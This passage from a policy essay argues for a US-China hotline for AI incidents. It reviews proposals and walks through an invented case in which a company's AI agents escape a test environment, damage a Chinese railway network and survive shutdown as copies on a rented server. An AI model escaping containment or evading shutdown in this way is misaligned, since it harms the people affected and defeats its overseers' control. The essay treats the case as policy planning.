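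They also broadly agree that the two countries can exchange facts about accidents without trusting each other's intentions. Sun says the channel requires only that both sides acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities", and China-US Focus makes the same argument about AI failures and accidents.

The main disagreement is about scope. Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel voluntary and handle clearly hostile government acts elsewhere. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes copying the 1971 accident agreement and adding advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. The consultant Paul Triolo would have the governments define red lines, which MacCarthy and Schonander consider too ambitious for now. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a hotline alongside human control over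 consequential cyberattacks. Chinese scholars such as Cai Cuihong put more weight on reciprocity, including in sharing incident reports.

IST has also worked on warnings that come before any harm. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe presenting in China a method borrowed from intelligence agencies for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. If both governments watched for the same signs, they could agree on when to call. But a government that called would be admitting a weakness before anything had gone wrong, so such warnings probably belong in a later version of the channel.

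### An invented case, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing several hundred AI agents, and some of them escape and damage the scheduling network of a Chinese freight railway. The railway also moves military equipment, so Chinese officials have reason to suspect sabotage. The events and times are invented.

| Hour | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents get out of their test environment and onto the internet. | |
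| 2 | | They enter the railway's network and delete files. Trains stop. |
| 3 | An engineer notices strange traffic and begins shutting the agents down. | The railway reports the intrusion, and investigators trace it to American servers. |
| 4 | The company calls the government's duty desk. | Beijing asks through the channel whether Washington knows anything. |
| 5 | The desk sends its first message. | The duty officer acknowledges it. |
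| 8 | The desk sends detailed times and a digital fingerprint of the company's records. | Investigators compare the times with their own records. |
| 9 | The company believes that every agent has stopped. | Investigators still see activity from two unlisted addresses and report it. |
| 14 | The company finds copies of the agents on a rented server and has it shut down. | The activity stops. |
| 48 | The desk sends a list of the files the agents deleted or copied. | Engineers use the list to repair the network. |

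The message at hour 5 might read:

> An American company lost control of AI agents during a test. Some appear to have entered a Chinese railway network and caused damage. The company is shutting them down, but we cannot confirm that all have stopped. This office knows of no US government involvement and is checking with other agencies. Please block the attached network addresses. We will write again within three hours.

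The message does not flatly deny government involvement, because a duty officer cannot know within an hour what every intelligence agency has been doing. It also does not promise that the damage is over. If it had promised that, the two unlisted addresses would have made Washington look dishonest four hours later.

Beijing can check some of this at once by comparing the addresses with the railway's records and seeing whether blocking them helps.

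The fingerprint at hour 8 is a short code calculated from the company's records. Changing even one character in the records would produce a different code. The company can send the code before its lawyers have agreed to release anything. When it later hands over the records, Beijing can recalculate the code and, if the two match, know that nobody has altered the records since hour 8. If the company makes a separate code for each part of the records, it can release the parts about the railway and withhold the rest. The method cannot detect whether someone falsified the records before hour 8.

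Even genuine records would not show whether somebody had wanted the agents to escape. The best evidence that nobody did is the help itself, because a government trying to stop Chinese trains would not tell Beijing how to restart them until they had been stopped long enough to serve its purpose. Help at hour 5 is therefore much more convincing than the same help at hour 48.

### Objections

Washington or Beijing could blame rogue AI agents for a deliberate attack as well as for a real accident. In a role-playing exercise reported by DefenseScoop (2024), one country's weapon killed the other's pilot, and the side responsible tried to show that an algorithm had gone wrong. The participants quickly recognised that in such a tense relationship "nobody's going to believe either side".

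Any government can already make this excuse on television, but a channel can make it harder to abuse. The agreement could require anyone who claims an accident to supply addresses, records and help within hours, so that a claim without them would count against the government making it. As in the earlier example with invented probabilities, a message is informative only if an attacker would be less likely to send it than a government that had a real accident. A patient attacker could still meet these requirements once or twice, so a notice of an accident should never oblige the victim to stop defending its network or to give up a claim for compensation.

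A warning may also reveal what a country's AI can do. The railway's investigators would already have many traces of the agents, so sharing addresses and file lists would reveal little more. The software flaw that the agents used to get in is harder to disclose. China needs to know about it to keep other intruders out, but the same flaw may exist in American systems, and American spies may have been using it themselves. Sending the details to the software's maker instead would let it fix the flaw for everyone without giving Beijing a means of attack, though intelligence agencies would probably still object. The alert would also reveal, however it was worded, that an American laboratory had lost control of its agents.

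Duty officers could start to ignore alerts if they received too many. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 306 cases of AI systems slipping out of control in July 2026. If a tenth of those seemed worth reporting, the desks would receive about one a day. Only events that met the threshold would count as urgent. Most of the others could go into a monthly summary, which would give staff practice without waking anyone. This would work only if officials resisted the temptation to mark everything urgent to protect themselves.

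The last objection is that governments may set up a channel to avoid limiting dangerous development. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the planned dialogue and channel would not restrain AI innovation in either country and have no means of enforcement or verification. Abiri calls for talks on pre-release duties because notification works only after something has gone wrong.

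The objection would be stronger if Washington and Beijing were ready to accept a limit that the channel would replace, but there is no sign that they are. Earlier notification agreements did not prevent stricter ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their accident agreement in 1971 and limited missile defences the next year. After Chernobyl, however, governments took only five months to agree on reporting nuclear accidents but more than eight years to adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants.
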